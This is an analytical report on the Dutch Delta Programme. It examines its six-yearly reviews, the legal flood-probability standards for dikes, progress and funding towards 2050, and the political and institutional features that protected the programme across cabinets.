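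KNMI is still studying the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet and possible changes in ocean circulation. The government's network of flood protection experts wants a broader comparison of several strategies over the next 100 to 150 years, including their costs and benefits to society. The equivalent network for fresh water stressed how urgent the shortages are and asked for research on several extreme events happening at once.

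### The reviews of 2020 and 2026

The strategies can change every year, but the six-yearly review is more thorough. The partners go through all the main decisions and regional strategies together and consider whether new developments require a different course. They do this even when no single signal is strong enough to prompt it.

The first review ran from 2018 to 2020 and examined the decisions and strategies of 2015. The results went into the Delta Programme 2021. In the accompanying letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat wrote that the review had adjusted the course where necessary and that the programme had broad support. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds voor het jaar 2021* (2020), members of parliament asked how the government would keep the budget sufficient for all the new tasks up to 2050.

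The commissioner issued a warning without waiting for the six-yearly review. A chart in his published advice, starting in 2022, compares the work done so far with what a safe delta would probably need in 2050. The Deltaprogramma warned there that the country would fall behind on its tasks at the present pace, but could still keep up if it worked much faster. It added that the tasks would grow further towards 2100.

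The partners had better information for the second review. The review chapter of the Deltaprogramma's *Naar een nieuwe balans in de leefomgeving* covers KNMI's 2023 climate scenarios, updated scenarios for the delta, the sea level research, the Signal Group, and advice from young people. On 7 September 2026 Delta Commissioner Co Verdaas handed the results to Karremans. In the Deltaprogramma's (2026) summary, the conclusion was that continuing on the present course is not an option and that several parts of the approach need a transition.

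The new direction is to live with water as well as fight it. Large works on the main rivers, lakes and coast are still worthwhile, but the country can no longer rely on them alone. Regional water systems and the use of land have to change too. The Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026) describes the main changes, and the Deltacommissaris adds more in the Delta Programme 2027:

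- **IJsselmeer:** Verdaas advises adjusting the lake's level step by step so that it can supply more fresh water. Half the country depends on it when there is no rain. Water boards would have to rebuild their inlets, and marinas would have to adapt to low water.
- **Salt:** The country should accept that some areas will become saltier.
- **Rivers:** The authorities should widen the rivers at bottlenecks and reserve the land for this soon.
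- **Drainage:** IJmuiden, and eventually the Afsluitdijk, will need large new pumps, which will cost billions of euros more.
- **Land use:** The authorities should set concrete goals for adapting to the climate and monitor progress towards them.

The authorities will keep other parts of the strategy, such as strengthening dikes and adding sand to the coast. In June, Karremans called the present combination of dikes and closable barriers a good and cost-efficient basis. The statement that the present course is not an option therefore applies much more to fresh water and land use than to flood protection.

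The IJsselmeer advice is a good example of a pathway in use. The earlier plan allowed the lake's summer level to vary by 0.2 metres and kept a larger change as an option for later. Verdaas now recommends that the government start on that option. He did so after a summer of drought and water shortages, the third such year since 2018. Measures under the current freshwater plan, for which the authorities had set aside 800 million euros from 2021 to 2027, had limited the damage. The commissioner gave his advice after weighing the evidence, not because a signpost had reached a value that triggered the change. The dry summer made people more willing to listen.

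The review also calls on the authorities to publish expected water shortages and set goals for freshwater availability. The programme's search for freshwater tipping points had already stopped by 2017 because the goals were vague, and they are still imprecise nine years and two reviews later.

### The choices that were put off

The largest choice is what should eventually replace the Maeslant storm surge barrier, at the mouth of the Rhine and the Meuse near Rotterdam. The government could build another barrier that stays open most of the time, or close the connection to the sea permanently. An open channel lets in salt when the rivers are low and becomes more dangerous as the sea and the river flows rise. Closing the connection would have far-reaching consequences for the port. The second review does not choose between these options and recommends more research on how to keep the salt out.

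The commissioner and the minister give different reasons for starting to prepare. According to the Deltaprogramma, work on successors to the old barriers has to begin now because the climate is changing faster than expected. In his June letter, published by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, Karremans expected that the Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers would, because of their age, need replacing between 2070 and 2100, when the sea will probably have risen by about 70 centimetres.

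Either reason supports an early start. If the next barrier takes 44 years, as the Delta Works did, and has to be ready by 2070, work on it should start in 2026. A single barrier may well take less time, but the government first has to choose between an open and a closed channel, and the port's companies need to know its choice long before construction begins.

For this and other large choices, such as how to deal with extreme sea level rise or changes in the rivers, the review sets up three agendas. A development agenda prepares the decisions, and a knowledge agenda covers the research they require. The third, the *borgingsagenda*, is meant to get the agreements into the policies and work of the national government, provinces, municipalities and water boards. According to the Deltaprogramma, some of these choices are not yet necessary or possible, but all need timely preparation. This approach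 is sound when a choice depends on new evidence. But ministers could also use it to put off choices they don't want to make, because an agenda does not oblige anyone to decide.

The strategic choices for the coming years now have to go into the National Water Programme. The Dutch government plans to send a draft to parliament in early 2027, invite comments for six months and adopt the final version at the end of the year.

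## Legal dike standards as binding triggers

The legal dike standards oblige the authorities to act, unlike the Signal Group's warnings. Dutch law sets a maximum probability of flooding for every stretch of the main flood defences, and the authorities must meet all these standards by 1 January 2050.

The primary defences are the dikes, dunes, dams, locks and storm surge barriers that hold back the sea and the large rivers and lakes. Together they are about 3,500 kilometres long and are divided into 237 sections, each with its own standard.

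### From a chance of death to a flood probability

Before 2017, managers checked whether a dike was high and strong enough to withstand a prescribed extreme, such as a very high river level. The current standards limit the probability of a flood, regardless of how the dike fails.

The starting point is the risk to a single person. Under the "basic protection level", nobody behind a primary defence should have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. As Tieman explained in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), this takes account of whether people can reach a safe, dry place in time. In simplified form, the calculation for a section is:

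permitted flood probability = 1 in 100,000 ÷ (share of people still in the area × their chance of dying in the flood)

The assumption about evacuation alone can change the standard by a factor of ten. If half the residents get away in time and the flood kills 2% of those who stay, any given resident has a 1% chance of dying when the dike fails, so the yearly flood probability may be at most 1 in 1,000. If 95% get away, the chance of dying falls to 0.1%, and the flood probability may be as high as 1 in 100.

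The standard can be stricter than this where a flood would cause great economic damage, kill many people at once or disable infrastructure of national importance. For example, if a flood would cost 10 billion euros, the expected loss is 10 million euros a year at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 and about 3.3 million at 1 in 3,000. Counting only the damage, strengthening the dike to the higher standard is worthwhile if it costs less than about 6.7 million euros a year.

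The deadline is 2050 because the calculations include the population and economic growth expected up to then. A rising sea makes the existing standards more expensive to meet, but does not in itself require new ones.

### Why each section has two values

The legal standard for a dike section is the highest flood probability the law allows. It is called the lower limit (*ondergrens*) because it sets the least protection the section must offer. The signal value (*signaleringswaarde*) is usually a smaller probability, so a weakening dike reaches it first. In adaptation pathways terms, the lower limit is the tipping point and the signal value is the trigger.

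The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit van 8 september 2025 tot wijziging van het Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2025) lists a signal value of 1 in 3,000 a year and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000 for dike section 228. If an assessment put the section's flood probability at 1 in 2,000, it would have passed its signal value but still meet the legal standard, and its manager could start preparing a reinforcement. If the flood probability doubled every 20 years, the manager would have 20 years to finish the work before the section fell below the standard. With only one value, the work would start when the dike was already too weak, and people would live behind it until the work was finished.

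It is less clear how strongly the signal value binds anyone. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat wrote in 2023 that a manager "can" start preparing once a section passes it. The Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, the national inspectorate for the environment and transport, used "can" in one chapter of its *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) and "must" in another. Both bodies say the aim is to finish the work before the section reaches the lower limit.

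The early warning also depends on gradual change. If engineers discover a new weakness, a section can pass both values in one assessment. For some sections the two values are the same, so there is no early warning.

### Who assesses, pays and builds

The cycle involves several parties:

1. The water boards, and Rijkswaterstaat for the national works, assess their own defences at least once every twelve years and report to the minister.
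2. The inspectorate checks each assessment on the minister's behalf and issues a statement of conformity if it follows the rules.
3. The directorate of the Flood Protection Programme (*Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma*, HWBP), an alliance of the state and the water boards, decides which projects start when. The more a section falls short, the more urgent the work.
4. The programme subsidises each project phase by phase, and the directorate checks after every phase whether the project is still within the agreed limits.
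5. The water board carries out the work.

A water board needs the statement of conformity to get money from the programme for a reinforcement, so it has good reason to do the assessment properly. The Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, which checked the assessments, had comments on 67% of the draft reports, and in a few cases its supervision changed the verdict on a section.

The state pays half the cost of the programme. The water boards together pay 40%, and the board that carries out a project is supposed to pay the last 10%. The state pays for all of Rijkswaterstaat's own defences through a separate programme. Because the water boards share costs, a board with many weak river dikes does not have to raise all the money from its own residents. Delta Commissioner Verdaas praised this solidarity in his 2025 letter to the minister (Deltacommissaris).

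The water boards' 10% share was meant to make them careful with money, but in practice they have paid almost nothing. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Resultaten evaluatie Waterwet, subsidieregeling HWBP en herijking HWBP* (2025) explains why. The programme fixes the subsidy in advance from an estimate and does not adjust it afterwards to match actual costs. The water boards carry the risk of setbacks, so they estimate high, and whatever they don't spend reduces their own share. The fixed subsidy did improve project management and make overspending less likely.

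The *Bestuurlijke afspraken herijking Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (Rijk en waterschappen, 2025), an agreement made in June, requires water boards to save the unspent part of their 10% for later reinforcement projects. The alliance will also build a joint reserve for risks that a single project can't control, so boards no longer have to include them in their own estimates. This should bring the estimates closer to the real costs, although the partners want five years to see whether it works.

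### What the first assessment found

The first national assessment under the new standards described the state of the defences on 31 December 2022:

| Category | Meaning | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | Well within the signal value | 7 | 3% |
| A | Meets the signal value | 60 | 25% |
| B | Past the signal value, within the lower limit | 24 | 10% |
| C | Beyond the lower limit | 85 | 36% |
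| D | Far beyond the lower limit | 61 | 26% |

Of the sections, 62% did not meet the legal standard. The ministry had expected many to fall short, because the standards were partly stricter than before and were designed for 2050. But the two values have so far had little chance to work as intended. Only 24 sections were in category B, where the manager has been warned and the section still meets the standard, and 16 of these belonged to one water board, Limburg. For 146 sections the warning came too late, because they were already beyond the lower limit.

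River dikes did worst, and all seven sections managed by the water board Aa en Maas were in category D. The dunes along the North Sea met the standards almost everywhere. Earlier river projects had mainly given the water more room, to compensate for dikes that were too low. Newer knowledge showed that many dikes were also too weak, for example because water can flow underneath and carry sand away. Better engineering knowledge can therefore create a lot of work even if the climate does not change.

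These verdicts are less precise than a standard such as 1 in 1,000 implies. The software could not yet calculate exact flood probabilities, so the managers only determined roughly how far each section was from its standard. Some managers found the calculated probabilities higher than they expected from experience. According to the Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport, defences often turn out stronger when the calculations improve. Another 49 verdicts were provisional, all for sections that the managers could show were not in category D.

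A section of flood defences is judged by its weakest point. The sections containing the Maeslant and Ramspol storm surge barriers failed, but the assessment also covered the adjoining dikes. All six of the country's storm surge barriers met their separate standard for closing reliably.

The length of failing sections is a poor guide to the work required. Sections in categories C and D had a combined length of about 2,600 kilometres, but in 2023 the dike managers estimated that almost 2,000 kilometres needed reinforcement. Havekes, Koster and colleagues (2017) had given a figure of 1,500 kilometres in *Water Governance* when the standards were new. A closer study then reduced the managers' estimate to about 1,400 kilometres, mostly because only parts of a failing section need work, though the next assessment may change it again.

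### Progress towards 2050

By January 2026, after ten years, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres met the standard, an average of about 23 kilometres a year. To finish the other 1,170 by 2050, the alliance would have to complete about 49 kilometres a year, twice its past pace. The 2025 agreement counted all 1,400 kilometres as still to do, which would require about 58 a year.

The average of the first decade may be too pessimistic, because a programme needs time to get going. More than 70 projects are under way, and the programme for 2024 to 2035 covered 936 kilometres. But the national government and the water boards acknowledged that some projects miss their milestones every year and that costs are rising faster than inflation. Money reserved for a late project cannot go to another, so new projects have to wait or water boards have to advance the money themselves.

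The protection of people is also improving slowly. According to the Deltaprogramma, 80% of people had the basic protection level in 2020, and 83% are expected to have it in 2030. The remaining 17% would then have to get it by 2050.

The estimated cost has grown since the government designed the standards:

| Year of estimate | Cost up to 2050, billion euros | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8.5–13.8 | 2013 |
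| 2023 | 15.7–32.9 | 2023 |
| 2025 | 14–23 | 2024 |

About 12 billion euros is available, so the shortfall on the latest estimate is 2 to 11 billion. The Delta Programme as a whole expected to spend about 38 billion between 2015 and 2050, about 9 billion over its budget of 29 billion, mainly because more dikes need upgrading than previously thought.

The first funding gap is from 2030 to 2036, when the programme needs an extra 2.5 billion. The water boards unanimously offered to pay half if the state did the same (Unie van Waterschappen (2024)). Grinwis (2024) pointed out in a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s*, that the state had not reserved its half in the Delta Fund. The ministry has since reported agreements on extra funding for these years. The partners will decide by 2030 whether more money is needed after 2036.

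The legal deadline seems to have helped here, although the standard does not itself provide funding. The water boards offered money more than five years ahead so that the 2050 deadline could still be met, and the state accepted that it had a legal responsibility to contribute. The Signal Group has obtained less with a warning.

### When a dike falls short

The Environment Quality Decree requires authorities to meet the standards from 1 January 2050, according to the text published by IPLO, the government's information service on environmental law. A dike section that fails its assessment today has therefore not missed its deadline. The standards are "obligations of result", according to the version on Omgevingsweb, a legal news site, so an authority will have to achieve the required safety, not just show that it tried. The decree also allows exceptions.

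Until a failing dike is reinforced, its manager has a duty of care to make it as safe as possible with the means available. This can include better maintenance, more frequent inspections, practising the closure of locks, and plans for watching the dike and placing sandbags at high water. The inspectorate checks whether managers carry out these measures. The measures reduce the danger, but they do not bring a dike that is structurally too weak up to standard.

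The alliance mostly handles delays through discussion. If a project threatens to exceed its agreed cost, time or scope, the programme directorate first talks to the water board and offers expertise. The two must then decide together on any departure from the agreement, and the programme's board can raise the matter with the water board's own board. A water board may have to pay costs caused by inefficiency or culpable conduct. The directorate could withhold approval for the next phase, but this would delay the dike further.

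No court has had to decide what happens if the country misses the 2050 deadline. After that date, residents behind a substandard dike should have a stronger case, since they would not have to prove that the authority was careless. Dutch judges have enforced a dated target against the state before. In the 2019 Urgenda case, the Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020, but that order was based on human rights, so it does not settle how a court would treat a dike standard. A judge could order the work or award damages, but the dike would still take years to build.

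The law's main weakness is that it sets a final deadline but doesn't require a certain number of kilometres by 2035 or 2040. The next full report on the defences is due before 1 January 2037, and the one after that before 2049. If a typical project took twelve years, the last ones would have to start by 2038, so the 2049 report would come far too late to help. The alliance's five-yearly talks about the remaining work, next due in 2029, and the funding decision due by 2030 therefore matter more. Members of parliament asked whether the delays and rising costs endangered the 2050 goal. In its *Antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat replied that it would monitor the effect over the coming years so that the partners could make the funding decision.

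### How the standards can change

On 1 January 2024, the Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) moved the standards from the Water Act to an annex to the Environment Quality Decree (*Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*). The lower limit became an *omgevingswaarde*, or "environmental value", and the signal value became an "other parameter" for signalling. According to the Staatscourant (2022), the numbers would match those of 2017. The articles on funding stayed in the Water Act.

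Because the standards are now in a decree, the government can amend them after advice from the Council of State, without a vote in parliament. It used this power in September 2025 to make a set of changes. A minister who could not meet a standard might therefore find it easier to relax the standard than to pay for the dike.

The law requires a review of the standards every twelve years. The first review found no reason to change most of them, but 36 sections could qualify for a different value. In January 2026 Tieman proposed to relax eleven of these, including nearly all the standards on the Wadden Islands, off the northern coast. He did not propose to tighten any. On Schiermonnikoog, the permitted flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and most of a planned reinforcement would no longer be necessary. Another section needs a workable emergency procedure for closing a storm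 surge barrier before its standard can change. The other 24 are in the Meuse valley, where many floods pose no real threat to life and some dikes may lose their status as primary defences.

The technical case is reasonable. The original standards assumed that few people on the islands could reach safety in time, but under later plans there were enough places to shelter. Newer flood simulations also showed a lower chance of death in some areas. According to Tieman, everyone would keep the basic protection level, and money spent on unnecessarily strong dikes could not be spent where dikes were urgently needed. Deltares did the analysis, and the affected water boards accepted the method, though they would have liked to be involved earlier.

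Still, Tieman linked the exercise to rising costs, and every relaxed standard makes the 2050 goal easier to meet without strengthening any dikes. Regional leaders wanted a separate approach for the islands, but he refused because he wanted the same method everywhere. Using one method makes it harder to choose a standard to suit a region's budget. This safeguard depends on the assumptions being public, because a small change in how many people are expected to escape can remove the need for an entire dike project.

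## What protected the programme from elections, and where it fell short

The Netherlands has had six general elections and seven cabinets since Wim Kuijken became Delta Commissioner in February 2010. The office, the yearly programme and the Delta Fund still exist. But much of the work is late, particularly on fresh water, and some has hardly begun.

### Seven cabinets, seventeen programmes

| Cabinet | In office | What it did with the arrangement |
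|---|---|---|
| Balkenende IV | until October 2010 | Created the office; presented the first programme as a caretaker |
| Rutte I | 2010–2012 | Took the Delta Act through parliament; presented the 2012 programme as a caretaker |
| Rutte II | 2012–2017 | Cut the fund; adopted the programme's main decisions in 2014 |
| Rutte III | 2017–2022 | Appointed Peter Glas; completed the first six-yearly review |
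| Rutte IV | 2022–2024 | Was already a caretaker when Co Verdaas took office |
| Schoof | 2024–2026 | Withheld inflation compensation; presented the 2025 programme as a caretaker |
| Jetten | since 2026 | Withheld more compensation; received the second six-yearly review |

Caretaker cabinets presented six of the seventeen yearly programmes, those of 2010, 2012, 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2025. *Op peil* (Veld, van Vliet-Kuiper and colleagues, 2016) is the one evaluation that the Delta Act required. It covered the years up to 2015 and concluded that work on the programme had continued regardless of day-to-day politics, and the later record supports that conclusion.

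The right-wing PVV had been sceptical of the Delta Programme. During the debate on the Act, it proposed barring the commissioner from belonging to a political party, to keep out anyone from a party of "climate alarmism". According to Veld and colleagues, the motion failed because a majority thought it would infringe the commissioner's basic rights as a citizen. In 2024 the PVV joined the Schoof cabinet, and its member Barry Madlener became the minister responsible for water. He presented the Delta Programme that September, as his predecessors had done.

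The fund's money was less safe. In 2011 GroenLinks, the green party, worried that the fund would depend on political whims. State secretary Joop Atsma answered that the billion euros would remain at least a billion. Veld and colleagues report that all four rounds of national budget cuts in 2012 and 2013 included the fund. The last two cabinets withheld inflation compensation, and in October 2026 ministers moved money from new projects to maintenance. Still, no cabinet has closed the fund. In 2016 its income was arranged only through 2028, but later cabinets extended its estimates to 2039.

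### A minister who hoped to do without it

The programme's future was in more doubt in 2013 and 2014 than after most elections. The partners were about to finish the main decisions on flood protection, fresh water and land use, and the minister, Melanie Schultz van Haegen, expected that some of the remaining work would need less organisation. She told the House that she wanted the country eventually to no longer need a separate Delta Programme. Atsma had earlier thought there was enough work for a commissioner until at least 2028.

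Kuijken had asked two researchers at Erasmus University, Van Buuren and Teisman, to study how the programme should be run after 2014. They advised keeping its national character and thought the commissioner was still needed. The Delta Programme (2014) publicised their report, with the argument that someone had to guard the programme's coherence and make room for changes when a better option appeared. Schultz could have discounted the study because the commissioner had initiated it, but her own advisory committee on water reached much the same conclusion that August and recommended leaving his legal tasks unchanged. In 2016, Veld and colleagues also saw no reason to amend the Act.

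Schultz would have needed parliament's consent to abolish the office. The Christian Democrats had proposed an amendment to make the office optional, but they withdrew it when the House voted on the Act in 2011. Had it passed, it could have made a difference two years later. Schultz never tried to repeal the Act, so nobody knows whether the House would have stopped her.

The programme lost more momentum when it completed its plans in September 2014 than in any earlier change of cabinet. Until then, everyone had worked towards that date through a fixed series of steps, from analysing the problem to choosing a strategy. Responsibility then shifted to the regions, which cut back their project teams. Many people moved to other jobs and took their knowledge with them. Veld and colleagues found that the programme had in effect stood still for a while during the handover, and that the coastal team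 was still struggling to define its role in 2016.

### Late and over budget on fresh water

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published the most thorough evidence of failure, *Zorgen over zoetwater*, on 3 September 2026. The report found that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from the programme's first phase, 2015 to 2021, had run late. The 15 measures in the main water system, which central government manages, were three years late on average.

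Late measures almost always cost more than planned. The Delta Fund and the regions spent €513 million on the first phase, 40% more than the €365 million budgeted. New rules for the water level of the IJsselmeer were implemented five years late. Water managers need continuous measurements of the flow of the Neder-Rijn and Lek to divide scarce water among regions, but the measuring equipment was four years late.

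The minister had regarded these measures as easy, and many were already on the authorities' lists before the programme adopted them. The second phase, from 2022 to 2026, is also running late. The auditors concluded that the minister gave too little direction. They advised him to plan more realistically, make the goals for water shortages more concrete and get the House to pay regular attention to the subject.

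In *Towards a new balance in the living environment*, the Delta Programme published in September 2024, the commissioner had reported that the freshwater work was slowing. Parliament received the report with the budget, but the work stayed behind schedule. A yearly report lets members of parliament see a delay, but someone still has to act on it.

The Algemene Rekenkamer found that measures often ran on schedule when the minister paid part of the cost and involved water boards and provinces in time while the plans were being worked out. It therefore recommended permanent co-financing. The recommendation is sensible, but a minister may prefer to fund projects that are already well prepared and have local support, and such projects would probably have gone better even without the minister's money.

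The audit did not cover the dry summer of 2026. According to Deltaprogramma, measures such as winding streams and water buffers limited the damage that summer. Both accounts can be true, and if the measures work as well as the programme says, each year of delay does more harm.

It also matters that an outside body did this work. The OECD's *Water Governance in the Netherlands* (2014) had praised the Dutch record but found no independent monitoring of the water sector's financial performance. The sector relied on its own checks, such as comparisons between water boards. These can show whether a board managed an investment well, but not whether it needed the investment. The OECD suggested remedies including a regulator, a national observatory and an independent review reporting to ministers.

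The Delta Act required only one evaluation. Veld and colleagues advised holding regular, independent evaluations. They noted that the commissioner had requested most of the earlier reviews himself. This is to his credit, but it also means that he largely chose the questions.

### Decisions that others have to carry out

The programme's decisions take effect only when other authorities put them into their own plans and budgets. In 2014 the national government agreed to put its part into the National Water Plan (Staatscourant, 2014). In the same agreement, the associations of provinces, water boards and municipalities promised to encourage their members to put their parts into their own plans. On this wording, an association could keep its promise even if none of its members changed a plan.

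The second six-yearly review returned to the problem, and its background documents include a study by GovernEUR, Erasmus University and Savia of how far the programme's decisions take effect. Deltaprogramma lists the study under one of the priorities for the coming years, speeding up the work and strengthening the authorities' capacity to carry it out. Twelve years after the agreement, the partners evidently still regard carrying out decisions as a weak point.

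Housing policy shows how quickly a change of cabinet can weaken advice that has no legal standard behind it. In late 2021 Peter Glas advised the government to take much more account of flooding, drought and subsidence when choosing where to build. A year later the Rutte IV cabinet adopted the principle that water and soil should guide decisions about land use. In 2024 the Schoof cabinet softened this to "taking account of" water and soil, though it left the commissioner, the programme and the fund in place. The election therefore changed the part of Dutch flood-risk policy that most affected builders and municipalities.

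The OECD had described this problem ten years earlier. Municipalities and developers profit from new houses but do not necessarily pay for the extra pumps and dikes those houses need. They may therefore build in flood-prone areas, which puts more people at risk and raises the cost of protecting them for decades. A commissioner can warn against this, but a municipality that needs homes and income from land has good reasons to build anyway. The OECD recommended making anyone who builds in flood-prone areas pay these costs.

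Verdaas continued the argument in September 2024, recommending in the Delta Programme that the cabinet make clear what people may and may not do, temporarily or permanently, in areas set aside to store water in extreme conditions. He also wrote that investment plans still took too little account of extreme weather.

### One commissioner, three results

The best comparison for separating the explanations is within the programme itself. Flood protection, fresh water and spatial adaptation (adjusting land use and buildings to the climate) have had the same commissioner, the same yearly report and the same cabinets. Their results are very different:

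| | Flood protection | Fresh water | Spatial adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in the Delta Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| National legal standard with a deadline | Yes, 2050 | No | No |
| Investment from the Delta Fund in 2026 | €613.5 million | €58.4 million | No line of its own |
| Progress towards the 2050 goal, as reported in 2024 | 82% | About 10% | About 10% |

Flood protection, fresh water and land use all have the commissioner's office and the yearly report, so these cannot by themselves explain why flood protection is so far ahead. They may be necessary, but they were evidently not enough for the other two tasks. Flood protection also has binding standards, ten times as much investment as fresh water, and water boards that have built dikes for centuries.

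The share of people with basic flood protection was already 80% in 2020, so most of that figure predates the programme's recent work. The two figures of about 10% are very uncertain and measure progress towards much vaguer goals. Fresh water and spatial adaptation were also new subjects in 2010, while the Dutch state had been setting standards for dikes since the 1960s. The comparison therefore shows fairly clearly what was insufficient, but much less clearly why flood protection did better.

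Veld and colleagues asked people in the sector what would have happened without the programme. Almost all said that the new flood standards would not have come about. The great majority thought that policy on fresh water and spatial adaptation would have made less progress. The evaluators found this very plausible, although elsewhere in their report they wrote that new standards would probably have come eventually. The programme most likely brought them sooner and with more support. If so, the commissioner deserves part of the credit for what the standards achieved.

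Spatial adaptation is the clearest case of a task with little to protect it. It was not in the Act, had no precise goal and received almost no national money. In 2016 Veld and colleagues found that authorities could largely do as they liked, and that there were big differences between municipalities. They suggested adding the task to the Water Act in due course. In September 2024 the programme promised concrete goals, but in September 2026 the Deltacommissaris was still asking the authorities to set them.

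### Other funds, and Britain's climate committee

Other Dutch funds give some idea of what a legal form can protect. The coalition behind the Schoof cabinet took money from three of them in 2024:

- **Rural transition:** The previous cabinet had reserved about €24 billion to reduce nitrogen pollution, restore nature and change farming. Parliament had not yet passed the bill for the fund, and the new coalition dropped it.
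- **Growth:** The National Growth Fund, set up to invest €20 billion in research and innovation, did have its own act. The coalition let existing projects continue but cancelled the remaining rounds, worth €6.8 billion.
- **Climate:** The Climate Fund also had its own act. It survived, with a smaller budget.

The two funds with an act kept their existing projects or most of their money, while the one without an act disappeared, which suggests that a statute helps. But the Growth Fund also shows that a statute does little to protect uncommitted money, which is consistent with what happened inside the Delta Fund.

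The Delta Fund differs from these funds in other ways. It also pays for the upkeep of existing works such as sluices, which a cabinet would still have to fund if it abolished the Delta Fund. The water boards, which contribute to the dike programme, would object loudly to abolition. Parties disagreed about the purposes of the other funds. The farmers' party BBB, which joined the coalition in 2024, had grown by opposing the nitrogen policy that the rural fund was meant to finance. Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

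Dutch law does not require the cabinet to give reasons for rejecting the commissioner's advice. In Britain, the Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on limits for greenhouse gas emissions and reports every year on progress. The government has to answer the progress reports in Parliament, and it must publish its reasons if it sets an emissions limit different from the one the committee recommended.

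British governments set the first six limits in line with the committee's advice, so the stronger duty may have helped with targets. But Britain still had trouble turning advice into works, even though its advisers had more independence and a stronger right to an answer than Dutch advisers had. In its 2025 report on adapting to climate change, including flooding, the committee found that progress was too slow, had stalled or was going in the wrong direction. Britain also lacked a fund and water authorities like the Dutch ones, so the committee had fewer partners with their own money.

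British experience also shows that agreement between parties can end. Hardly any members of Parliament voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, but in October 2025 the leader of the Conservative Party, which had supported the Act, promised to repeal it. Dutch parties have agreed on the Delta Act since 2011, which is slightly less time than the British agreement lasted.

### Whether the calm hides political choices

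Veld and colleagues counted "depoliticisation" among the Act's benefits, meaning that a long-term view had separated water policy from current political disputes and so kept the House calm about it. Their report could also support a less favourable reading.

In 2014, forty independent reviewers from Knowledge for Climate, a Dutch research programme, examined ten documents that explained the programme's choices. They observed that the programme had let the preferences of today's administrators and society constrain choices for the next hundred years. It could instead have started from an analysis of the water system and relied more on innovation. They asked the programme to distinguish more sharply between scientific findings and political considerations. If a document mixes the two, a reader may mistake a decision about whose interests count for a technical result, and so see little reason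 to argue with it.

Some people told Veld and colleagues that Dutch sobriety had softened the more drastic parts of the Deltacommissie's advice, such as the much higher water level in the IJsselmeer and the extreme climate scenarios. They thought the programme had settled for what the authorities already knew and could do. Others warned that the close network of water officials might become complacent and inward-looking. Citizens, some businesses and other sectors did not feel part of it.

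Elected councils and water boards have to adopt the regional plans, and the House can debate the programme every year. The commissioner can't overrule these authorities, so often nothing can be built unless they agree. The forty reviewers found the main decisions clearly presented and argued, and saw no need to consider fundamentally different solutions. Veld and colleagues themselves approved of the programme's sobriety and thought the facts supported its choices well.

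The reply is more convincing for dikes than for fresh water. Almost everyone behind a dike wants it to hold, so the disagreements are mostly about design, cost and timing. But when a dry summer leaves too little water for both a nature reserve and a tulip grower, at least one of them gets less than it needs. The programme kept these conflicts quiet partly by leaving its freshwater goals imprecise, and its unanimous support in the early years may have depended on that. By 2026 the second review was calling for explicit goals and for accepting that some areas will turn salty. The conflicts will be harder to keep quiet once particular farmers know that their land is in those areas.

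### How strong the evidence is for each feature

One country's history is not enough to separate the causes. The statute, the fund and the commissioner arrived within three years of each other, in a country that already had water boards and where people remembered the 1953 flood. The grades below are therefore judgements about how well each explanation fits the record and the comparisons.

| Feature | What it probably protected | Evidence |
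|---|---|---|
| Broad party agreement | The arrangement as a whole, mainly for flood protection | Fairly strong |
| Statute | The office and the yearly cycle | Moderate |
| Water boards with their own taxes | Dike work and part of its funding | Moderate |
| Delta Fund | Delayed projects and long planning | Moderate; weak as protection against cuts |
| Yearly reporting duty | Continuity of the plan | Moderate; weak for getting work done |
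| Commissioner's standing | Cooperation, especially before 2014 | Moderate for the early years, weak since |
| Memory of 1953 | Public consent in general | Weak |

Party agreement ranks first among the programme's protections because it predates the others and has survived difficult tests. The Act became law under Rutte I, when, according to Veld and colleagues, climate change was something of a political taboo. A PVV minister later kept the programme going. The contested rural fund had no such agreement and disappeared. But parties may have agreed so easily because the commissioner could not force anything on their voters. The agreement also extends much less to housing and farmland, where the Schoof cabinet readily changed course.

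The office worked for 23 months before the Act was in force, and Kuijken's first two programmes came out in that time. This weakens the case for the statute, but the bill was already before parliament and the partners expected it to pass, so the period does not show how long an office without a legal basis would last. Most people whom Veld and colleagues consulted thought the legal basis was more than symbolic. The evaluators agreed, but judged that the authorities' way of working, cooperating as equals and establishing the facts together, had contributed more.

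The water boards raise their own money, which no cabinet can redirect in a spring budget. According to *Uitvoeringskracht* (2026), an issue of the Dutch journal Water Governance, the average board collected €188 million in taxes in 2024. For all 21 boards, that is about €3.9 billion, roughly twice what the Delta Fund spends in a year. About 40% of it went to treating waste water. The OECD saw the boards' taxes and elected assemblies as part of a robust system with limited political interference. But after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, national politicians pressed for abolishing the boards. The boards responded by concentrating on cutting costs, as Michaël Bentvelsen of their association explains in Water Governance. They now have to replace much old infrastructure, mainly for waste water.

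The fund gave water policy a regular budget. Previously, officials had to find money for each project or programme separately. The fund also provided the first substantial national sum for fresh water, €150 million up to 2021. Unspent money carries over, which helps delayed projects survive. But evidence from 2012, 2013, 2025 and 2026 indicates that this arrangement does not stop a cabinet from reducing the fund's income.

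The programme appeared every September both before and after 2014, but energy fell once the partners had no common decision to prepare. The yearly duty to report had not changed, so it cannot explain the earlier energy on its own. A shared deadline for a joint decision probably mattered more, although the loss of regional staff also contributed to the decline.

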